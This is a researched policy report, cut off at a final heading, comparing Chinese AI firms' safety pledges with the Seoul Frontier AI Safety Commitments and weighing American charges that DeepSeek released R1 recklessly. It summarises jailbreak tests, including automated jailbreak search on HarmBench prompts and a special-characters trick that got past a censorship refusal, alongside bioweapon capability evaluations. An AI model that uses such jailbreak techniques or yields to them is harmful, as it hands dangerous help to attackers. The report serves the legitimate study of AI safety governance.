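# Chinese AI companies' safety commitments and the charge of recklessness

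## The charge of recklessness and what a safety commitment can show

Since 2024, most leading Chinese AI developers have made public promises about the safety of their models. Zhipu, a Beijing company known abroad as Z.ai, signed international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge that December, and an expanded version came out in Shanghai in July 2025. Chinese institutions have also published frameworks for managing severe risks, and DeepSeek, the developer best known abroad, has published a peer-reviewed paper on its R1 model in *Nature*.

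Over the same period, American AI companies have accused Chinese developers of recklessly releasing capable models with weak safeguards and no published assessment of severe risks, such as a biological attack or an AI system escaping human control. The accusation concerns frontier AI, which means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. Whether the Chinese companies' safety commitments answer it depends on what each side put in writing, and when.

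### The accusation

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, made the case to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 25 June 2025. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) conceded that every powerful model carries risks, including Anthropic's, because a system that is good at biology is also good at the dangerous parts of biology. He argued that Anthropic and its American peers test for such abilities and restrain them, whereas DeepSeek's systems carry the same risks without the restraints. He said the main sign of intervention Anthropic could find in them was an effort to keep answers in line with Communist Party doctrine. He added that DeepSeek, unlike every American frontier laboratory, had published no policy obliging it to test its models for dangerous abilities.

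The evidence covers both models and companies, but how a model answers is only indirect evidence of how its developer behaved. A developer can release a model that answers almost anything after testing it thoroughly in private, or publish a good policy and ignore it.

OpenAI made a different complaint. The Decoder reported that, in a filing to the US government, OpenAI called DeepSeek "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to compromise critical infrastructure. No safety commitment or safety test could settle this worry, because it is about who controls the company.

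### The evidence of early 2025

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Its performance shook financial markets. R1 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters, run them on their own machines and modify them. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can cut off a customer who asks how to build a hydrogen bomb, an example Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave in an interview with ChinaTalk. DeepSeek can't do this to people who run R1 on their own machines. Amodei still thought the distinction between open and closed models was somewhat overblown, because how powerful a model is matters most.

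The first round of evidence came from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its developer wants it to refuse. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*, gives a simple example. DeepSeek's chatbot changed the subject when users asked what happened at Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989, but it answered accurately when a user asked about "Tank Man" and told it to use special characters.

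On 31 January 2025, researchers from the American technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a more systematic test. They drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests in seven categories, and used an algorithm to search for a jailbreak for each one. They set the randomness of the models' answers to zero to make the results reproducible, and used both software and human reviewers to check whether a model had really complied. The test cost less than $50. R1 complied with all 50 requests.

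The researchers ran the same procedure on five American models, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*. OpenAI's o1 failed on 26% of the prompts, and Capacity reported 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Meta's Llama 3.1, also an open-weight model, failed on 96%, as Futurism noted. With 50 prompts, Llama and R1 differ by only two, which is too small a gap to mean anything. The test supports the claim that R1 had almost no resistance to a cheap attack, but not the claim that this failing was peculiar to Chinese models.

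HarmBench covers copyright violations and harassment as well as chemical weapons, so a 100% failure rate on it does not measure catastrophic risk. Cisco's researchers suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods may have weakened its safety mechanisms, but they had no differently trained version of R1 for comparison. Cisco also sells a product that tests and protects AI systems, and the same article recommended this kind of third-party protection. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

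Jailbreak tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, but not whether it could help to cause severe harm if it complied. Developers use dangerous-capability tests to measure that. In a "capture the flag" challenge, for instance, the model has to find and exploit a software vulnerability in a controlled environment.

Anthropic ran tests of both kinds on DeepSeek's models. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early February 2025 that one test checks whether a model can generate information about biological weapons that is not on Google and is hard to find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did worse than basically any other Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing such information, but he gave no numbers. He also said he did not think the models of the time were "literally dangerous" in this way, though they might become so later that year or the next.

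The written versions are more careful. In a letter to the White House science office on 6 March, Anthropic (2025) stated that R1 had answered most questions about biological weaponization, even when the intent was plainly malicious, and that DeepSeek did not show direct national-security capabilities. In June, Clark gave figures for R1-0528, DeepSeek's May update. It refused 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. The gap was large, but the Claude models still answered about half the questions, and one only just met the 50% refusal rate that Anthropic expects.

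Clark's capability results point the other way from his refusal results. On a set of evaluations about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, the updated R1 scored about 22 out of 100, up from 17 for the original, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. When Anthropic had the updated R1 speed up the training of another AI model, its median gain was 8.5%, against 200% for Claude Opus 4 and 400% for an experienced human engineer. The exception was the hardest questions from one evaluation of biological weaponization, where the R1 models beat the newest Claude models and both beat human experts. Still, in *Questions for the Record*, the written answers he submitted to the committee on 10 September, Clark (2025) concluded that the R1 models did not create materially new national-security risks.

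Anthropic's tests are good evidence that R1 was poorly guarded but weak evidence that it was dangerous. The charge of recklessness also requires showing that DeepSeek released the model without testing it for dangerous abilities. A developer that had tested for these abilities and found them modest could defend releasing a model that seldom refuses. Clark's criticism in September 2025 was that DeepSeek had not disclosed what testing it did, if any. That is a fair criticism of its transparency, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek tested the model.

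Anthropic is also an interested party, since it competes with DeepSeek and, in the same submissions, asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Clark wants evaluations of this kind to stay private so that developers cannot train towards them. This is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot rerun the 24 questions. US government testers later ran their own comparisons.

### What a company promises

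Companies answer the charge of recklessness with several kinds of documents. The most demanding is the safety framework, in which a developer names the dangerous capabilities it will look for, sets thresholds for them and states what it will do when a model reaches one. Anthropic's framework, as Amodei described it in February 2025, has a series of levels, and a model that reaches a specified level of capability triggers the next set of measures. The company rated itself at the second level at the time, which calls for ordinary corporate security. The third calls for protection against theft of the model by strong non-state groups, and the fourth and fifth for protection against states.

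A threshold, or red line, is the point at which extra safety measures start. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* compares setting one to defining a heatwave, where somebody has to decide how many hot days are enough. Many published thresholds, including Western ones, rely on words such as "severe" without a measurement, so the developer has to judge when it has crossed its own line.

In the Seoul Commitments of May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, with risk thresholds, before the next summit in France in early 2025, according to the UK government press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). In the extreme case, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.

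The Chinese industry pledge of December 2024 commits companies to less on this point. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found strong similarities with the Seoul commitments, and sometimes identical language, in the promises to red-team models for severe threats and to be open about the models' limits. But he also observed that the Seoul text centers on red lines, while the Chinese text focuses on data, infrastructure and open-source releases.

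DeepSeek signed that pledge, so one sentence in Clark's written answers is too strong. He wrote that DeepSeek "has not publicly committed to the basics of responsible model development and deployment", nine months after it had publicly committed to several of them. The basics he then named were a safety framework and disclosure of testing before release, and he had a point about those. Much of the argument over Chinese safety commitments is about the difference between signing a pledge and publishing a framework.

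### One word, two meanings

The Chinese title of the industry pledge uses the word *anquan* (安全), which translators can render as "safety" or "security". In English, "safety" usually means protection against accidents and unintended harm, and "security" means protection against enemies and attack. *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, points out that when a Communist Party plenum called for oversight of AI *anquan* in July 2024, the official English version used "safety", whereas translations of some earlier documents had used "security". The English title of the July 2025 framework uses both words.

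In Chinese regulation the word also covers content safety, which means keeping a model's outputs within legal, social and political limits. The developer of a public chatbot must register it with the government. According to Concordia AI, the developer tests the model against a bank of questions on matters such as "core socialist values" and discrimination, regulators get access to the model before its release, and both provincial and national authorities have to approve it. Developers had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024. So a Chinese company can truthfully say that it tests its chatbot for *anquan* before release and mean that it has checked how the chatbot talks about Tiananmen. This legal requirement also explains why Anthropic found political conformity in DeepSeek's models and little else.

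Three bodies recur in the documents. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which issued the industry pledge, is a consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is that ministry's think tank and runs the AIIA's secretariat. Singer notes that recommendations from AIIA working groups in 2019 and 2020 fed into China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a voluntary pledge from the AIIA may be an early version of later regulation. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of universities and state-backed research centres, including CAICT, that represents China among national AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its formal relationship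 with the government as ambiguous and reports few signs that it would test models itself, as its British and American counterparts do.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | Zhipu and 15 other companies agree to the Seoul Commitments |
| July 2024 | A Communist Party plenum calls for oversight systems to ensure AI safety |
| December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies, DeepSeek among them, sign the industry pledge |
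| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 31 January 2025 | Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania publish their jailbreak test |
| 5 February 2025 | Amodei's account of the bioweapons test appears |
| 7 February 2025 | News breaks that 01.AI, a second Chinese developer, has joined the Seoul Commitments |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA launches beside the Paris AI Action Summit |
| 6 March 2025 | Anthropic writes to the White House about R1 |
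| 25 June 2025 | Clark testifies to the House committee |
| 26 July 2025 | CAICT and its partners publish the 2025 Commitments Framework in Shanghai |
| 10 September 2025 | Clark submits his written answers |

Zhipu signed the Seoul Commitments eight months before R1 came out, and the 17 companies signed the Chinese pledge one month before, so neither document can be a response to the DeepSeek shock. The summits are a better explanation for both. The organisers of the Seoul Commitments approached several Chinese companies beforehand, and Singer believes the Chinese pledge drew directly on the Seoul text.

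Commitments made after January 2025 may have been responses to the charge, but their timing doesn't prove it. MLex (2025) reported 01.AI's signature a week after the Cisco test, but this was also just before the Paris summit, when signatories were supposed to have their frameworks ready. CnAISDA appeared in the middle of the uproar, but one of its leading figures, Zeng Yi, had shown a slide naming such a network at the United Nations in September 2024. The 2025 framework also builds on an earlier text. A claim that a Chinese commitment was an answer to Western criticism therefore needs evidence about that particular commitment.

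### Four questions for every case

An outsider can check whether a company has published a safety framework by a given date. The industry pledge's call for "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" offers no comparable test, and Concordia AI noted that the pledge, unlike the Seoul text, had no timeline.

Observers learn little about how careful a company is from a promise that a careless company could keep just as easily. A company can set up a safety team by paying some salaries, but it could lose its place in the market by withholding a finished model that has crossed a threshold.

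Judging whether a safety commitment changed a company's conduct requires comparing what the company tested and disclosed before and after it signed. Practices that Chinese law already required, especially content testing, do not count as change, and neither does anything the company was doing anyway.

A company can have several audiences in mind when it signs a safety commitment. Zhipu signed an English text that the British and South Korean governments announced. The 17 companies signed a Chinese text from an alliance under their own ministry, and that ministry can help or hinder them in ways no foreign critic can. Foreign customers and investors may also read these commitments.

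## Zhipu and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

When Zhipu signed the Seoul Commitments in May 2024, it agreed to publish a safety framework before the next international AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. It missed that deadline. In the first half of 2026 it acknowledged that it still had no official public framework, although it had twice reported during 2025 that it had one.

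### What the signatories promised

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), copied in AGORA's online archive of AI laws and policies, is a short text. It has a general undertaking followed by eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes".

The companies began by promising to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and to show how they had done so by publishing "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the French summit. They also listed what the text calls current best practices, including red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), protecting unreleased models from theft, and reporting what a model can and cannot do.

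The first outcome covers risk management. Under paragraph I, a company promises to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Under paragraph II, it sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company can reduce it. The company has to explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples of situations that would breach them, and monitor how close its models are to crossing them. The companies also agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

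Under Paragraph III, the companies commit to describing the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds. Paragraph IV covers models that reach a threshold anyway. A company may continue developing or deploying such a model only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards is below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, it must not develop or deploy the model at all. Under Paragraph V, the companies commit to keep improving their methods.

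Meta's framework shows how the parts fit together, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2025), a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Meta first describes scenarios that could end in catastrophe, such as a small group making a biological weapon. If a model gives no significant help with any of them, Meta can release it. If it gives significant help but would not uniquely enable a scenario, Meta will not release it. If it would uniquely enable any scenario, Meta will stop developing it.

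Paragraph IV concerns the risk that remains after safeguards, so a company can release a model with dangerous abilities as long as the safeguards work. A company can less easily promise this for an open-weight model, because users can retrain it until it no longer refuses anything. Zhipu releases open-weight models, so a serious framework from Zhipu would have had to state the level of ability at which it would stop releasing the weights.

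Under the second outcome, internal accountability, companies agree to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep the other promises. Under the third, they agree to be transparent about how they are carrying out the commitments, and to explain what part governments, academics and the public play in assessing the risks. They may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but they should still share these with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. This exception covers details of implementation and does not excuse a company from publishing a framework.

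Signing required little of the companies. The commitments are voluntary, each company sets its own thresholds, and the text neither appoints anyone to check the results nor sets a penalty for missing the deadline. Some observers had doubts on the day. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) noted that four major developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, to open their models to testing before release. Politico had reported in late April that three of them had yet to give the British testers that access. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

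### How Zhipu came to sign

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in Beijing in 2019, and the company has released its GLM models since 2021, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). MLex reported that Zhipu's backers include Alibaba companies, Tencent and Xiaomi. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments. Alibaba and Tencent, which had both backed Zhipu and develop their own models, did not sign.

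The UK government did not explain in its press release why no other Chinese company had signed. Zhipu's leadership may have cared more about AI safety. Zhang Peng, the chief executive, called ensuring AI safety a "crucial responsibility" in a statement for the press release. In October 2025 he also signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute, which issued the letter, found no signatures from the leadership of any other company in its index, although some staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed.

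The organisers also had good reason to want a Chinese company to sign. The press release mentions China in its opening summary, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called it a "world first" to have companies from so many parts of the globe agree to the same commitments. Ya-Qin Zhang, a professor at Tsinghua, welcomed a "diverse group of Chinese, American and international firms", though only one of the firms was Chinese.

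The Chinese government did not adopt the summit's main political text. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the leaders who did, representing ten countries and the European Union. This matters for the company commitments because signatories are supposed to define their thresholds with input, "as appropriate", from their home governments, meaning the government of the country where each is headquartered. Zhipu's home government was China's, whose required pre-release tests mainly concerned content.

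Two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed on 7 February 2025, three days before the start of the summit that marked the deadline for publishing a framework. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), organisations were added to the list that day. MLex identified them the same day as 01.AI, MiniMax and the American companies Nvidia and Magic. Kai-Fu Lee founded 01.AI to build open-source language models. MiniMax develops chatbots and multimodal models and also has backing from Alibaba and Tencent. The additions brought the total to 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba had still not signed by June 2026.

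### Whether Zhipu published a framework

In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest, three analysts of Chinese AI policy, wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that compliance with the Seoul Commitments was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. Two months later, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed 12 companies with published safety frameworks. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has followed these frameworks since the first came out in September 2023. Its list does not include Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI.

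A grading sheet that the Future of Life Institute compiled in November 2025 appeared to contradict this. Its entry for Zhipu reads "Safety Framework is published & Implementation in progress", but this repeated Zhipu's own answer to a questionnaire. In its full report of December 2025, the institute attributed the claim to the questionnaire and added that "no public framework is found online". It also noted in the report's detailed comparison of the companies' frameworks that it could not find one for Zhipu.

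The 2025 evidence left some room for doubt, because an outsider's search can miss a document, especially one in Chinese. Zhipu removed that doubt the following year, when it answered the same question for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. The company chose "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The framework had therefore also not appeared with Zhipu's stock-market debut in Hong Kong, which CAISI dates to 8 January 2026. CAISI calls Zhipu the first major Chinese AI developer to list.

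The published answers do not show why Zhipu gave the other answer both times in 2025, when the option it chose in 2026 was already on the questionnaire. Zhipu may have been thinking of an internal policy it was already carrying out and overlooked the word "published", or it may have wanted to look better than it was.

Zhipu's other answers changed too. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published the company's first set of answers in July 2025 and has since asked it nearly the same questions twice more.

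| Question | Mid-2025 | October 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the safety framework | Published, implementation in progress | Published, implementation in progress | None officially published yet |
| Plan for keeping human-level AI under control | Yes, but internal | No, but working on one | Yes, but internal |
| Written policy to notify an authority if a model passes the "unacceptable-risk" threshold | Yes, the regulator | Yes, the regulator | Yes, the regulator |
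| Technical staff working on safety | Declined to answer | 20 to 30, across three teams | More than 10, in a "Safety Center" |

The staff numbers don't necessarily mean that Zhipu cut its safety work, because the larger figure includes evaluation and post-training teams, which prepare models for release in general. When asked about research teams in 2026, Zhipu named only the Safety Center and described its job as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. This suggests that Zhipu had little dedicated research on the severe risks that the Seoul text is about.

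The answer on notification is harder to interpret. The questionnaire defines an unacceptable risk as a level that bars a model's release under the company's own safety framework. Zhipu answered that it must notify a regulator when a model exceeds that level, but it has published no such level. It may have a private threshold, or its answer may refer to Chinese law, which already requires AI providers to remove illegal content and report it to the authorities. That law mostly concerns content safety, so complying with it would not show outsiders how Zhipu handles biological or cyber risks.

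Zhipu reported some practices that correspond to parts of the Seoul text. In mid-2025 it said that, before releasing its then-current frontier model, it had trained the model to excel at dangerous tasks in biology, chemistry, cyber-offence, persuasion and politics to see how far it could go. This is one of the more relevant tests for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads the model could do the same. OpenAI and xAI said they had not done it, and OpenAI explained that it did not release the weights of those models. Zhipu also reported in October 2025 that it let outside evaluators publish their findings without censorship, which the institute commended. If these answers are accurate, Zhipu was doing some of what it had promised. But the answers included no results, and the company's other answers are too inconsistent for readers to rely on these alone.

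The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but this would be a weak defence for Zhipu's lack of a framework. Zhipu made a similar argument in mid-2025, when it explained that it preferred not to release its plan for controlling human-level AI because its models had not reached that level. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute chose companies for its index from those with the ten best-performing models on LMArena, a public leaderboard, and Zhipu was among them. Naver and G42, from South Korea and Abu Dhabi, were not, though both had published frameworks. In June 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model available at the time.

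Zhipu's record supports the narrowest part of the recklessness charge, that Chinese developers publish no policy for severe risks. Clark made this complaint about DeepSeek, which, unlike Zhipu, had never agreed to publish one under the Seoul commitments.

### The other signatories

Several Western companies did no better, or only slightly better. Of the 20 signatories, eight were missing from METR's list in December 2025: the American companies IBM and Inflection AI, Samsung, the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute, the three Chinese companies, and the French developer Mistral, which still had no published framework in June 2026. The formal version of xAI's framework dates from 20 August 2025, six months after the deadline. It sets numerical limits, such as a model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but the Future of Life Institute found no link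 between these limits and particular safeguards. The framework of Cohere, a Canadian company, covers risks including malware and discriminatory outputs, whereas most others are mainly about weapons and cyberattacks. METR found no capability thresholds in Cohere's framework and no conditions for halting development or deployment. Nvidia's framework has no capability thresholds either.

Some signatories outside China also failed to publish a framework, but at a lower rate. By December 2025, nine of the 11 American signatories had published one, as had three of the six from countries other than the US and China, but none of the three Chinese signatories had. If the eight companies without a framework were a random selection from the 20, the chance that they would include all three Chinese ones would be about one in 20. Still, three companies are a small sample, and two of them signed just before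 the deadline.

The commitments probably pushed some companies to act. METR studied three frameworks in August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit, and 12 in December 2025. But regulation also caused some of the later activity. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to set measurable tiers of risk. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reported that several American companies had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

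Zhipu has taken no public position on the European code, and the Chinese standard for managing AI risks in organisations is voluntary. Zhipu's record is consistent with doing what its own regulators require and treating the rest as optional. American companies may be similar, since the companies with the best-documented frameworks are now legally required to have them. Anthropic, though, published its framework in September 2023, before any of those rules applied.

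### A promise without a document

Zhipu benefited from signing because its name appeared beside those of Google and OpenAI in an announcement by two governments. The British government also benefited, because it could present an agreement that included companies from the world's two biggest AI powers. The framework was the burdensome part for Zhipu. If Zhipu had listed the abilities that would stop it from releasing a model, customers, rivals and foreign governments could have checked every later GLM release against that list.

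The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025, before the deadline. This may also have made the company less eager to finish a process that Western governments had started. But Zhipu kept courting foreign opinion. It answered all three of the Future of Life Institute's questionnaires, while DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the last two, and Zhang signed the superintelligence letter nine months after the blacklisting. These statements and survey answers did not restrict what Zhipu could release.

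Some of the companies that did publish have since retreated from the hardest promise in the Seoul text, which was not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot reduce. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause on their own if they approached a red line. Anthropic's February 2026 policy, for example, turned binding commitments into industry-wide recommendations that the company does not promise to follow alone. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain the change publicly. Outsiders could compare the versions and criticise the changes because these companies had published their earlier policies. They cannot do this with Zhipu because it has never published the conditions under which it would hold a model back.

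## The Chinese industry pledge of December 2024 and its 2025 successor

On 24 December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, Zhipu and 16 other Chinese companies signed the industry pledge. Of the 17, only Zhipu had already signed the Seoul Commitments. The pledge doesn't require signatories to publish a safety framework, so Zhipu could comply with it while breaking its Seoul commitment to publish one.

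CAICT, not the companies, drafted the pledge and released it through the AIIA, according to CAICT's report on AI safety governance in industry, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), which appeared in January 2026. The companies may have commented on drafts, but CAICT credits only itself.

### Who signed and who did not

The AIIA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists its signatories at the end under their legal names, some of which are hard to recognise. Beijing DeepQuest is DeepSeek, Shanghai Xiyu is MiniMax, Beijing Zero One Everything is 01.AI, and Beijing Volcano Engine is a subsidiary of ByteDance, which developed TikTok.

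Of the 17 signatories, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are start-ups that build large language models. Alibaba, its affiliate Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent are big technology companies. iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm are older AI companies, and 360 sells security software. China Mobile and China Telecom, which signed through its AI subsidiary, are state-owned telecom operators.

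Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, did not sign. This is a significant gap because in January 2025 Singer named Moonshot alongside DeepSeek as a start-up whose reasoning model competed with OpenAI's o1. StepFun, another Chinese model developer, did not sign either. Its co-founder Zhu Yibo did sign a scientists' statement in July 2025 calling for red lines on AI behaviour, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter about that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai.

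By then five more companies had joined the pledge: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecom equipment maker ZTE. None is known mainly for building frontier models. CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026, so Moonshot and StepFun had probably not joined.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) calls the pledge the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken.

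### The six commitments

Under Commitment I, each company appoints a leader responsible for AI safety and security, sets up specialised teams, and manages risks throughout a model's development and deployment. It also sets "realistic safety risk baselines" and adopts "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". Each company chooses its own baselines. They are minimum standards for its products rather than thresholds of danger like those in the Seoul Commitments, so a company could meet them all without checking whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

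Under Commitment II, companies pledge to have experts red-team their models before releasing or updating them. For large models, they give priority to testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These tests check whether a model is reliable enough to use, for example whether a medical chatbot recommends the right dose. The commitment does not mention biology, cyberattacks or weapons.

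Commitments III and IV apply ordinary information security to AI. Companies promise to look for data poisoning, which is tampering with training data to change how a model behaves. They also promise to encrypt the data their services handle, and to stop models from leaking business secrets or users' private information. They promise regular penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, and an incident response plan for the software and hardware that run their models.

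In Commitment V, on transparency, companies pledge to disclose their safety measures, explain a model's capabilities, intended uses and limitations, and warn the public of risks through model documentation or service agreements. A company could meet the commitment to warn the public with a paragraph in its terms of service.

Under Commitment VI, companies promise to do research on frontier safety and publish their findings. They also promise to study "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in new applications, such as AI agents and "embodied" AI, which includes robots. This is the closest the pledge comes to addressing the worry that humans could lose control of an AI system, but a company can study the problem without changing its release plans.

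The signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but no stakeholder has the job of checking on them.

### Comparison with the Seoul Commitments

| Subject | Seoul Commitments, May 2024 | Industry pledge, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Yes, as one of the current best practices | Yes, before each release or update, with priority for reliability in fields such as healthcare and finance |
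| Safety teams | Companies assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Companies appoint a leader and set up specialised teams |
| Transparency | Companies publish a safety framework and report what models can and cannot do | Companies disclose safety measures and models' abilities, limits and risks |
| Data security | No specific promise | Protection against data poisoning, plus encryption and access controls |
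| Infrastructure security | Protection of unreleased models from theft | Monitoring, penetration tests and incident response |
| Open-source models | No specific promise | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Thresholds | Companies set and explain thresholds for intolerable risk | None, only baselines that each company sets |
| Promise to halt | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | None |
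| Deadline | The French summit of February 2025 | None |

The first three rows show why Singer saw convergence, but he overstated the similarity when he wrote that both texts promise red-teaming to identify severe threats. Both promise red-teaming, but the Chinese text contains no phrase about identifying severe threats, so the two texts direct the method at different problems.

The open-source clause, which has no counterpart in the Seoul Commitments, matters because several of the signatories release open-weight models, but it leaves "appropriate" undefined. In July 2025 CAICT issued the Open-Source Safety Initiative for Large Models with the UN's industrial development agency, the British Standards Institution, Ant Group and others. According to City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025), the initiative calls for safety standards,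 secure open-source infrastructure, responsible use and inclusive international collaboration. None of the four specifies when a model is too dangerous to release openly.

Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government counting on AI to help the economy. He adds that Beijing may also have wanted to show it was embracing AI, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies did lasting damage. He has no account from the people who drafted the pledge.

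CAICT knew about frameworks with thresholds. When it asked the signatories to report on their progress, it pointed them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. Yet when CAICT summarised the Seoul Commitments in its January 2026 report, it described them as a promise to develop models responsibly and complete specified tests before release. It left out both the thresholds and the promise to halt, so their absence from the pledge also looks more like a choice than an oversight.

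### The trust of the global community

The signatories are unusually open about one reason for signing, stating in the pledge's opening paragraph that "self-discipline commitments are key to earning the trust of the global community".

The sentence is direct evidence that the pledge was meant to win legitimacy abroad, but CAICT wrote it, so it is better evidence of the think tank's aims than of DeepSeek's or Tencent's. Wanting trust also doesn't make a promise empty, since a company can earn trust by testing its models carefully and publishing the results. The sentence doesn't show whether the signatories meant to earn it that way.

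The signatories give another reason in the same paragraph, "to seize this new round of development opportunities". They promise that "high-level" safety will support "high-quality development", a standard phrase in Chinese economic policy. Singer calls this language "Party-speak" and thinks it has a purpose, because ideas last longer in Chinese politics when officials can trace them to Chinese roots. He compares the pledge with China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing launched two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023.

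CAICT, which led the work on CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), worded one sentence differently for foreign and Chinese readers. In the English version, commitments to self-discipline are a foundation for gaining the trust of "the international community", while in the Chinese version they are key to gaining 社会信任, the trust of society.

CAICT also cited foreign approval to its domestic audience. In the Chinese announcement that accompanied the text, it claimed that foreign colleagues at the conference had highly praised China's work on voluntary safety commitments, but it did not name any of them.

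### What the 2025 Commitments Framework added

CAICT presented the new text on 26 July 2025 at a World AI Conference session, together with Tsinghua University, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and a second government-linked think tank. CnAISDA hosted the session, which was the first of the conference's main sessions to focus on AI safety. A senior official from China's economic planning agency said there that institutions had set up CnAISDA with government support. Concordia AI counts this as the first public confirmation from an official.

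The first five commitments stayed the same in substance, although the English version now pairs "security" with "safety" in many places. The 2025 version changed the sixth commitment and added a seventh.

Under the new Commitment VI, companies pledge to assess how people could abuse AI systems in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios". This brings the text closer to the Seoul Commitments, which address severe harm. But the text defines neither phrase and does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks, even though CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned at the same session that advanced AI could be misused in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

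CAICT also removed the 2024 wording about bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and embodied AI. The 2025 text thus added misuse by people but dropped the only phrase that had hinted that an AI system might itself escape control. The newsletter noted that the references to agents and embodied AI had disappeared, but it did not draw this conclusion. The change may have been editorial, because Chinese experts publicly warned about loss of control at the same conference. Even so, a company that relies on the 2025 text has less reason to study the problem than it had before.

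Commitment VII is new and covers international cooperation. Companies promise to take part in global discussions of AI safety, share their experience of identifying and reducing risks, and help the public learn about AI. This fits the role of CnAISDA, which is mainly a channel to foreign counterparts. Elmgren and colleagues reported in October 2025 that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget.

The additions contain no threshold, promise to halt or deadline.

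### Whether DeepSeek dropped out

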